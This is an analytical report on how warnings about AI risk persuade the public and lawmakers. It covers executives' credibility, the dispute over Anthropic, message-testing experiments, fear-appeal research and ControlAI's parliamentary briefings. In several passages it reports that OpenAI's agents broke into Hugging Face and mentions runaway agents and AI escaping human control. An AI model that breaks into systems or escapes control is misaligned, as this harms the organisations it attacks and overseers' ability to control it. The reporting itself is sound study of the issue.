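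People with a bad reputation can also be persuasive when they argue against their own interest. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had participants read the views of either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal on how much power the courts should have. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when arguing for weaker courts, but was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when arguing for stronger ones. An AI executive who asks for stricter AI rules seems to be in a similar position to the criminal who argued for stronger courts.

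The comparison with a criminal who argues for stronger courts works only if the audience agrees that the speaker stands to lose. A criminal clearly does, but Amodei's critics dispute whether Anthropic would lose from a slowdown. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei's proposal would concentrate power in Anthropic's hands. Listeners who accept that will hear the essay as a sales pitch, while those who have never thought about it may hear a confession. Company heads are therefore probably unreliable messengers even when they are right, because the same words can persuade one person and put off another.

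The hype objection doesn't easily explain why Hinton and Bengio, who don't run AI companies, give similar warnings, or why Coxon and Hubinger said what they did. The argument that no airline would advertise its crashes is a weaker defence of the companies than it sounds, because passengers avoid an unsafe airline to protect themselves. A law firm that uses Anthropic's model to draft contracts is in no more danger from a runaway AI than a law firm that doesn't, so a company can probably warn about catastrophe without losing many sales.

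Companies may also issue some warnings for legal reasons. Anthropic warned potential investors in its draft prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while describing a path to a valuation of over $2 trillion. Companies that sell shares in the United States have to disclose serious risks, and shareholders can sue if they don't, so lawyers may have insisted on the warning.

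The rules a company asks for are better evidence about regulatory capture than its tone. A firm that wanted favourable treatment would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and protect it from lawsuits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law with risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. It also says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with a new AI law shouldn't protect a company from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). This goes against Sacks's view that companies are trying to replace product liability with an approval process.

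It doesn't settle the matter, though. Anthropic can pay for testing and auditing more easily than a start-up can, so even fair rules could favour large companies. An essay also costs much less than lobbying, and the text of the bills a company supports would be a better test. However, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already runs a 14-day version of one of the new proposals, the speed limit, internally.

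### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement that Amodei signed, the Center for AI Safety, released a statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. It also says the company uses its reputation for safety to win over investors and the public, has weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

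Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories a rare coalition. They include Soares and Guillaume Verdon, who is better known online as Beff Jezos and campaigns for faster AI development. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Geoffrey Irving, whose estimate of a 50% chance of extinction appeared earlier, also signed. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop commitments to pause on its own.

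The coalition held together because people who want AI development to stop could sign the statement because Anthropic is racing, and people who want less regulation could sign because Anthropic lobbies for more. Their agreement is impressive as a judgement on one company, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is. Some signatories also have commercial interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes freely downloadable models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company.

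The statement's complaint is that Anthropic doesn't act on its warnings, not that the warnings are false. Research on climate scientists suggests that this kind of complaint can damage a messenger's credibility. In 2016 Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber had people read about a researcher who gave advice on saving energy. Participants found the researcher less credible, and were less willing to follow the advice, if they learned that the researcher used a lot of energy at home. A later study found that communicators could regain much of their credibility by cutting their own emissions. A slowdown that Anthropic imposed on itself, and that visibly hurt its business, might have a similar effect.

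Amodei argues that Anthropic reduces the risk by taking part in AI development. The November essay describes a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are compatible with commercial success and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies soon become more interested in that practice. Amodei argues that the approach works better for a company that is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Amodei admits to many mistakes in handling this tension, but says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. Amodei considers stopping neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

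Altman's promise of outside evaluators is a fair example of the race to the top, because it came within hours of Amodei's. It also shows the limits of the idea, since OpenAI copied a weaker version two months later. Mowshowitz objects that if even Anthropic's standards are far too low, getting rivals to match them isn't worth speeding up the race to superintelligence. Anthropic and the critics who share its fears seem to disagree mainly about whether good conduct by the leader makes up for the acceleration, and they could still disagree about this if they agreed on every fact about the company's conduct.

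The statement had little visible effect on investors. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day in the largest public offering ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The statement had over 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Investors may have disbelieved it, or they may have believed it and expected to make money anyway.

### Did the public change its mind?

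Most Americans don't trust the people who run AI companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of late September, 74% had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none at all. Another 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot. By comparison, 76% of Americans told Pew in October 2024 that they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest. The questions differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that scientists such as Hinton and Bengio start with much more public trust than executives such as Amodei and Altman.

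This distrust hasn't led the public to dismiss the danger. In the same poll, 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders, so at least 47% must hold both views. The two are consistent, because people have more reason to worry about a dangerous technology when they distrust those who control it. By the same arithmetic, at least 60% support the independent safety standards that several of these leaders, including Amodei, are asking for, even though they distrust the leaders themselves.

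It's much harder to tell whether the warnings persuaded anyone. Answers to Quinnipiac's questions about AI's harm and benefit in daily life barely changed between March and late September, two weeks after Amodei's essay, and the polls on the pace of AI were just as steady. If the essay and Coxon's resignation had transformed public opinion, some of these figures should have changed.

The polls could easily have missed a smaller effect. Quinnipiac interviewed about 1,200 adults in September, and if the March sample was similar, a real change of three or four points could be indistinguishable from sampling error. If a quarter of the public heard the warnings and a tenth of those people changed their minds, the national figure would move by only 2.5 points.

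Quinnipiac's question also fits Amodei's message poorly, because it asks whether AI is good or bad for a person's daily life, while he wrote about swarms of agents and AI that improves itself. Someone could find his essay completely convincing and still say that AI is good for their daily life. A question about human survival would have been a better test, but there is no earlier Quinnipiac figure on that question to compare with September's 73%.

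Even a large change between Quinnipiac's two polls wouldn't have shown that the essay caused it. In the six months between them, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other companies disclosed similar incidents, and towns across the country began fighting over data centres. Coxon resigned four days before the essay, and Trump dismissed such fears the day after it. If Amodei made some people more worried and Trump reassured others, the two effects could have cancelled out. Everyone in the country was exposed to the same events, so there is no comparable unexposed group to show what would have happened otherwise.

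The Harvard talk described earlier avoids some of these problems, because the same people gave estimates before and after it, with little time for anything else to change their minds. An argument can evidently shift the views of people who choose to listen to it, but most of the public saw only headlines about the September warnings, if anything.

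## Which messages about AI risk change minds?

Experiments can isolate the effect of a warning better than national polls, because researchers give different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. Academics and campaigners have tested messages about AI risk this way since 2024, and have also used looser methods from market research. Most of the effects they found are modest, and nobody has settled whether it is better to lead with extinction or everyday harms such as job losses.

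### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in the three online experiments mentioned earlier. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split between the United States and Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, on existential risk, present harms or AI's benefits, and a fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

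Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Headlines about existential risk raised the rating for catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't lower the rating for present harms, and may have raised it slightly.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk expected present harms to matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But the third and larger experiment found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so we should expect a few such results by chance.

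Warnings about existential risk could still distract institutions from other dangers, because a small government office can't investigate two dangers at once as easily as a reader can worry about both. *Existential risk narratives* studied individual readers, and a review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), notes that the study doesn't settle how such warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

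Participants thought AI was less capable of causing an existential catastrophe than present harms, and less likely to cause one within ten years. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally. The scale may partly explain this, since someone who gives job losses an 8 can't give extinction more than a 10. The result also resembles the earlier finding by Schubert and colleagues that most people don't see extinction as uniquely bad unless someone prompts them to think about the long term.

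### Which subjects do people find most compelling?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) recommends that campaigners start with harms people can picture in their own lives. In its October 2025 test, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each, judged by what would make them act, for example by signing a petition.

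Messages about jobs did best in the test, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An attack with an AI-designed virus would also be a catastrophe, so the test doesn't show that people reject every message about catastrophic risk, and they may only need to be able to imagine how the catastrophe would happen.

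Forcing people to choose between messages stops them from calling everything important, but the scores are only relative. The ranking could look the same whether all 18 messages would lead people to act or none would. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people often do badly. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can lower a theme's score a lot. Mental health scored poorly mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme was about average.

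Fraud ranked near the top in another survey from the same month. In *Study Report*, by Travis M., 403 American adults rated 16 concerns about AI for Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning. Misinformation came first, scams and manipulation second, authoritarian control third, job losses fourth and superintelligence thirteenth. Relationships with AI came second to last, but the list had no item specifically about harm to children, so this does not necessarily contradict the strong result for children.

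Political consultants have found that messages about AI and jobs can win votes. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines survey experiments on more than 1,000 videos and reports that populist videos about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. In one example, the speaker predicts that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and promises everyone affected a new job, free healthcare and protection from losing their home, paid for by companies and billionaires who profit from AI. Some viewers may have responded to the offer of free healthcare rather than to the warning about AI. The experiments measured support for a party, so they can't show whether anyone became more concerned about AI.

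Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed about 6,200 people quotations without naming the speakers. Among American voters, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment", and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. Only 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed. Politicians could use these results to choose safe lines. But the quotations may not have changed anyone's mind, because people may have held these views already and moral discernment is hard to object to.

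### Longer arguments

Some tests give people much more than a headline. The Harvard talk in March 2026 produced the most favourable result for campaigners who want to talk about extinction directly. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. The median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%.

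That median makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Kestin and Soares also broke down the results by how much people had already heard about the subject, and one person had heard nothing.

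| Had heard about AI as an existential risk | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row amounts to two people, so I wouldn't read much into it. The other rows suggest that arguments affect newcomers most, and the science-funding experiment in *The As-If Machine* gives this some support, though on a different subject. Writing a personal story changed the policy views of people who knew little about the issue by 0.32 standard deviations more than reading an expert's story did. The difference was close to zero among people who knew more.

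People who spend an evening at a talk about extinction are not typical newcomers, though. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys with the same wording, 70% of American voters and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed. A talk that persuades people curious enough to attend might bore or annoy others. The audience also answered the second survey right after the event, when some may have felt pressure to agree with Soares, and Soares himself co-wrote the study.

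*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) had a less self-selected audience, since participants signed up for a paid study about technology. Between January and May 2026, 815 Americans answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages about AI. Most read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, which described the technology either in human terms (models that "think") or in plainer ones. The humanlike language, which critics often blame for hype and misplaced fear, made little or no difference to what readers believed.

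Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of three articles on catastrophic and other severe harms. Afterward, they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The result on loss of human control was inconclusive, and they didn't become more likely to think AI would replace human workers. The packet seems to have made people gloomier about AI in general without clearly convincing them of a particular danger.

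Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, so the design is weaker than a randomised comparison. They also asked different questions about safety testing before and after, which could explain some of the apparent loss of confidence. The question about AI's effect on society stayed the same, so that result is more convincing.

Adding vivid detail may do little to raise concern among people who already know what a danger is. Clearer Thinking randomly assigned 200 of its participants to read a one-sentence definition of each of the 16 concerns, and 203 to read the definition plus a longer description with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale in the second group, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Travis M. concludes that more information doesn't meaningfully increase concern. That conclusion is a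 bit too strong, because even the short version told people what the danger was, and a sample of 403 could easily miss a small effect.

In a pilot study described in the forum post *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of participants said they were more concerned after about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks, and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. But participants were reporting their own change, and someone who has just read a warning may say out of politeness that it made them more worried. At Harvard, where the researchers compared answers from before and after, only a third of the audience gave a higher estimate of the risk after an hour.

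### A real incident as evidence

A real example may persuade people more than detail or authority. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups from July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it.

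The first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophic risk believable. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, as we might expect given how few Americans trust the heads of AI companies. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the break-in at Hugging Face. Participants who heard it no longer thought the future dangers were far-fetched, and many were horrified.

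Most of them hadn't heard of the incident before, which may help explain why the break-in hardly affected national polls. The story can frighten people who hear it in full, but few seem to have heard it that way.

Engagious doesn't report how many people took part, and it changed several things between the rounds. In the second script, it also added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. AI users had rejected the first claim because they didn't think they were getting dumber themselves. The Hugging Face story was probably the main reason for the difference, but a proper test would have changed only the story.

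Engagious recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving on to Hugging Face, then describing catastrophic dangers and finishing with specific rules. Conservatives reluctantly accepted rules such as a "kill switch" or mandatory incident reporting, but disliked "more regulation" as a general idea. Some liberals supported the rules but doubted that the government could enforce them.

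### Fear and efficacy

A frightening message may fail because the audience can't see anything useful to do. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain this. According to the model, people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could take it. People who judge efficacy to be high try to control the danger by acting, while those who judge it to be low try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, deciding that the danger is exaggerated or getting angry with whoever warned them.

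Suppose a homeowner gets a letter about radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in basements and cause lung cancer. The homeowner will probably use a cheap test kit if one comes with the letter, but may throw the letter straight in the bin if it says only that radon kills thousands of people every year.

A 1965 experiment on tetanus shows the difference efficacy can make. Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students either a very frightening or a milder leaflet recommending vaccination. The level of fear had little effect on how many got the injection. But the researchers also gave some students a campus map showing the health centre and asked them to plan when they would go. About 28% of these students got vaccinated, compared with 3% of those who read a leaflet but got no map. The study was small, but the gap is striking because every student could presumably have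 found the health centre without the map.

In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published the main meta-analysis of frightening messages, combining 248 samples with about 27,000 participants. On average, the messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. At that effect size, a randomly chosen person who had seen the more frightening message would score higher than one who hadn't about 58% of the time. The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when it didn't.

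Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear backfired, which counts against Witte's prediction that frightened people without a remedy will turn away. A stricter 2013 review by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues supports Witte's model better. It included only the six studies that varied both threat and efficacy and measured actual behaviour. In those studies, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. The two reviews suggest that a warning without a remedy is usually weaker than one with a remedy, and sometimes useless, but seldom harmful.

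Most of this research is about health, where people can protect themselves by getting a vaccine or quitting smoking. Individuals have no similar way to protect themselves from a superintelligence, so someone who fears extinction from AI has to believe that a law or treaty would work, that politicians might adopt it, and that a phone call or a vote would help. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, also focuses on efficacy: "It's about persuading people that they can make a difference" (quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*).

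Messages about jobs have their own efficacy problem. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely thought of AI and employment as a political matter. They thought it was up to them to retrain. A frightening message about jobs could therefore work as the model predicts and still lead people to retrain rather than contact a politician.

None of these AI studies gave two groups the same warning and only one of them a remedy, so we don't know how much adding a remedy matters in messages about AI risk. The closest evidence is a British dial test of five policy messages. According to *UK Compass*, the strongest ones named who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what should be done about it.

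### Extinction or everyday harms?

Supporters of leading with everyday harms can point to the message rankings and to the small size of the movement against extinction risk from AI. Transformer reports that a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, thinks much larger protests would be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. McCoy argues that these problems are all symptoms of a few unaccountable investors and executives gaining enormous power.

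Online search data gives some support to this view. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when the Center for AI Safety published its 2023 statement but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news outlets reported that 16-year-old Adam Raine had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. News of his death seems to have led more people to search for AI regulation than years of warnings about extinction had, though searches are a rough measure of interest and other news could have contributed to the increase.

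The main objection is that support won by campaigning on everyday harms may not extend to measures against catastrophic risk. The commentator Anton Leicht, whom Transformer interviewed, worries that a movement that takes up everyone's grievances would drop extinction risk from its agenda. He doesn't want a mass movement that leads with extinction risk either, and thinks the field's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. A popular campaign that went badly could damage both.

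Trippenbach and colleagues accept the real danger that a campaign about children could stall at age limits for chatbots. They hope that concerns about AI will instead merge into a single cause, as air quality, biodiversity and energy security did under "the environment". They think anger over a teenager's suicide could lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against larger dangers.

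Whether this works depends on the law. If a government requires companies to test chatbots for harm to teenagers, it has to hire people who understand AI models and give them legal powers, and it could later use both to regulate more dangerous systems. Neither an age limit nor the job guarantee in Blue Rose Research's video requires much of this. Even the testing might miss the most dangerous models if it didn't cover those that companies use only internally.

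The two causes can also conflict. A complete halt to AI development might cause at least a temporary recession, because so much investment now depends on AI. People who joined the movement to protect jobs would then have good reason to leave, while those who feared extinction would want to carry on.

Some evidence also suggests that talking directly about extinction works better than the rankings indicate. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines alone increased belief in the danger without reducing concern about present harms, so campaigners may not have to choose between them. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2* also found that people worry about both kinds of risk. In *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a volunteer who knocked on doors for candidates in the 2026 Democratic primaries reports that voters had recently become willing to discuss existential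 risk. But this is one enthusiast's impression, and voters who didn't want to discuss extinction could end the conversation.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a partial counterexample to the idea that the public can't engage with extinction. It reached a huge audience, and Trippenbach and colleagues accept that it affected opinion and policy. They argue that nuclear war was easier to imagine because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many people remembered bombed cities. AI has caused no comparable disaster. The reaction to the Hugging Face story suggests that even a much smaller event can help people imagine what might follow, if they hear about it.

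I think the right message depends on what campaigners are asking for. In Engagious's first round, people supported all six proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, and most Americans already want independent safety standards. Campaigners for measures like these can probably bring up extinction later or not at all. But a long pause or a treaty against superintelligence would mean giving up income and medical advances that people want, and I doubt voters would give these up to prevent online scams.

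### Salience, lasting change and behaviour

Most of the tests measured concern, belief or agreement within minutes of the message, but campaigners usually want people to give AI higher priority, keep caring about it and act.

People can believe AI is dangerous without considering it a priority. Most of the voters in Jain's poll who expected extinction didn't rank AI among their top issues, so a message could convince millions more people of the danger and still not make it a priority. Researchers could test this inexpensively by asking people at the end of an experiment to name the country's most important problem, as Gallup does. Hoes and Gilardi measured how important people considered other social issues, but their main article reports only the effects on beliefs about AI. Blue Rose Research found in early 2026 that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous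 year, although it still ranked only 29th of 39. Its data don't show which messages, if any, were responsible.

The effects of political messages often fade. In a 2006 experiment in Texas, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly varied when and where a candidate for governor advertised on television. The advertisements clearly increased the candidate's support, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week. Longer conversations can have more lasting effects. In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported that a ten-minute doorstep conversation, in which canvassers asked people about their own experiences of being judged, reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The Harvard talk was much longer than ten minutes, but Kestin and Soares have no later survey to show whether its effect lasted.

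Behaviour usually changes less than intentions do. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments and found that treatments which changed people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed their behaviour by only 0.36. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* compared messages by how likely respondents thought they were to make people act, so even the winners might produce fewer petitions and phone calls than respondents expected. Hoes and Gilardi came closest to observing political action, by giving some participants a petition for responsible AI development to sign. Their main article doesn't report how many signed.

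## What leads policymakers to engage with AI risk?

In 2026, many politicians who received petitions and phone calls about AI held hearings, signed letters or introduced bills to ban superintelligence, even though voters still ranked AI low among their priorities. Very little of this has become law, and it is hard to tell how much of the activity came from campaigning and how much from events.

### A legislator's incentives

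Members of Congress introduce thousands of bills in each two-year term, and usually no more than a few hundred become law. A member can work seriously on only a few subjects, and has good reason to pick ones voters care about. In the spring of 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* surveyed senior congressional staff on which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms. Of those staff, 93% named inflation and the cost of living, 74% named the economy, and 6% named AI or data centres.

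The staff seem to have judged voters' priorities fairly well, since only 4% of likely voters put AI among their top two issues in June. But they were describing voters' worries, so a staffer who privately feared a catastrophe would still have had good reason to leave AI out. Their answers also partly followed party lines, as 55% of Democratic staff and 20% of Republican staff listed health care. For AI, which neither party had yet made an issue of its own, the figures were 7% and 5%.

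Legislators' own outlook may affect whether they engage with AI risk more than fear of losing the next election does. Matsusaka (2025) compared legislators' votes on state laws with their constituents' votes on the same laws in referendums. Legislators in competitive seats did not reliably vote closer to their constituents' views than those in safe seats, and media attention made no reliable difference either. The evidence better fit the idea that voters get what they want by electing someone who already shares their outlook. If that holds for AI, replacing unconcerned legislators may do more than putting pressure on them.

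A legislator who is convinced that AI risk is serious may still be unable to do much. Party leaders largely decide which bills get a vote, and committee chairs decide which get a hearing. A member of the minority party can write to a company with questions but usually can't force it to answer.

Money affects who gets a legislator's time. Kalla and Broockman's *Congressional Officials Grant Access to Individuals Because They Have Contributed to Campaigns* describes an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet local members who had donated to campaigns. The organisation told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that these people were donors. Those offices made a member of Congress or a senior aide available three to four times as often as the others. The experiment did not measure the effect on votes, but access may matter more for a subject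 as unfamiliar as AI than for most.

Finally, a politician who warns that AI could end humanity risks looking foolish, and a first-term member from a marginal seat has more to lose than an established senator. Even Senator Bernie Sanders, an 85-year-old independent from Vermont with little left to prove, felt the need to say in a December speech that "some people will call me an alarmist", as Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

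### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, has tried to overcome these obstacles by talking to lawmakers one at a time. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes how one of the group's policy advisers did this in the UK between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the lawmakers sat in the House of Commons, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

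Getting the meetings was easier than expected. García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, which was slow, and then wrote to others and kept following up. Nobody got angry, and some said thank you. At the end of each meeting, García Martínez tried to ask for an introduction to a colleague.

Between 80% and 85% of the people who agreed to meet were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have none, so a 45-minute briefing gave them information their own offices couldn't provide. Several MPs and their aides said that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that hearing about the risks was a welcome change.

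García Martínez began the briefings by showing lawmakers the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and letting them read the list of signatories. García Martínez relied on the signatories' authority because a lawmaker who hears from a stranger that AI could cause extinction will ask how, and the stranger has to prove it. The conversation then turned to how developers train AI systems on data instead of writing them line by line, and how nobody understands very well what goes on inside them. García Martínez also compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies have to show are safe before the public uses them, and cited a YouGov poll to show that voters would approve of the same rule for AI. In the poll, 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

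The doubts were mostly practical. One aide thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. Others were defeatist, and asked how anyone could control such a powerful technology when governments hadn't even managed to get videos of suicides off the internet. When some suspected the company heads of hyping their products, García Martínez pointed to scientists such as Hinton and to employees who had given up shares to speak out.

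ControlAI ended each briefing by asking the lawmaker to support a public statement that acknowledged the concern that AI poses an extinction risk and called for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told ControlAI at the outset that no politician would put their name to such strong wording, but one in three did.

The campaign then grew quickly. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, reports that by January 2026 the organization had briefed over 200 parliamentarians with a team of fewer than 15 people (Andrea, 2026). More than 110 UK lawmakers supported the campaign, about half of those it had briefed. The success rate may have risen because the pitch had improved, or because lawmakers were more willing to sign once many others had. AI had also become more powerful and prominent in the meantime.

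Meetings, signatures, debates and laws are very different achievements, and the campaign has had much more success with the first two.

| Step | Result in Britain | What it asks of a lawmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | Over 200 parliamentarians briefed by January 2026, possibly including some abroad | Less than an hour |
| Signature | Over 110 UK lawmakers | A public position, but no decision |
| Debate | Two in the House of Lords by January 2026 | A speech on the record |
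| Bill | One to prohibit superintelligence, introduced in September 2026 | A vote, if the bill gets that far |
| Law | None | A majority, and in practice the government's support |

The 110 supporters are about one in 15 members of the British Parliament and the three devolved legislatures. That is a lot for a position that most politicians had never heard of two years earlier.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill on 8 September under a procedure that lets ordinary members make a short case for a new law. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that it would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence. On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency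 of the G20 next year to seek an international agreement. ControlAI published their letter.

The government said the bill wasn't the right approach, and bills of this kind seldom become law without government help. In October, ministers were still struggling to agree on how far their own rules should go and which risks to cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Backbenchers have kept pushing. Ben Lake, an MP for the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, wants binding rules on the most powerful systems and an international agreement to control them (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*). In mid-November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) announced that Lake would lead a debate on the subject.

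ControlAI says its work led to a series of Canadian parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Miotti, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute testified. With one employee each in Canada and Germany, ControlAI increased the number of lawmakers it had briefed in those countries from about 50 to over 100 in two months early in 2026.

In the United States, ControlAI has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025, and has helped people send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. It asks for a global ban on superintelligence and supports only measures that address the extinction risk. It therefore declines to back a halt to data centre construction, the one AI policy that large numbers of Americans have voted for.

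All these numbers come from ControlAI, which ended its 2026 summary with an appeal to donors. The signatures are public and easy to check, but it is much harder to judge whether the briefings caused the signatures, debates or hearings. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email. Some might have signed a letter without a briefing, after reading about runaway agents.

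A comparison group would help show how many lawmakers signed because of ControlAI's invitations. Suppose ControlAI had listed 400 lawmakers, invited a random 200 to a briefing this year and left the others until next year. If 60 of the invited lawmakers signed, including any who declined the briefing, and 20 of the others did, the invitations would have produced about 40 signatures. Without the second group, ControlAI could claim all 60. An organisation that began by contacting every lawmaker in the country could have run this experiment with little extra effort by randomising the order in which it contacted them.

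### What experiments on legislators show

Political scientists have run experiments of this kind on other subjects. The best known on constituent contact is by Daniel Bergan and Rick Cole (2015), who report that legislators were 11 to 12 percent more likely to back a bill when constituents phoned them in favour of it, even just once. The effect didn't depend on party or on how competitive the district was.

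In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether poll results change votes. They polled 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a 2008 special session, then sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. According to the abstract, quoted in Washington Monthly, those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion than the ones who weren't sent results. Many had apparently wanted to follow their voters but didn't know what their voters thought.

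In a later study, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited more than 2,300 American legislators to look up their constituents' opinions online. Only 11% did, and they were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents believed. Poll results may therefore need to reach legislators when they are already facing a decision on the issue.

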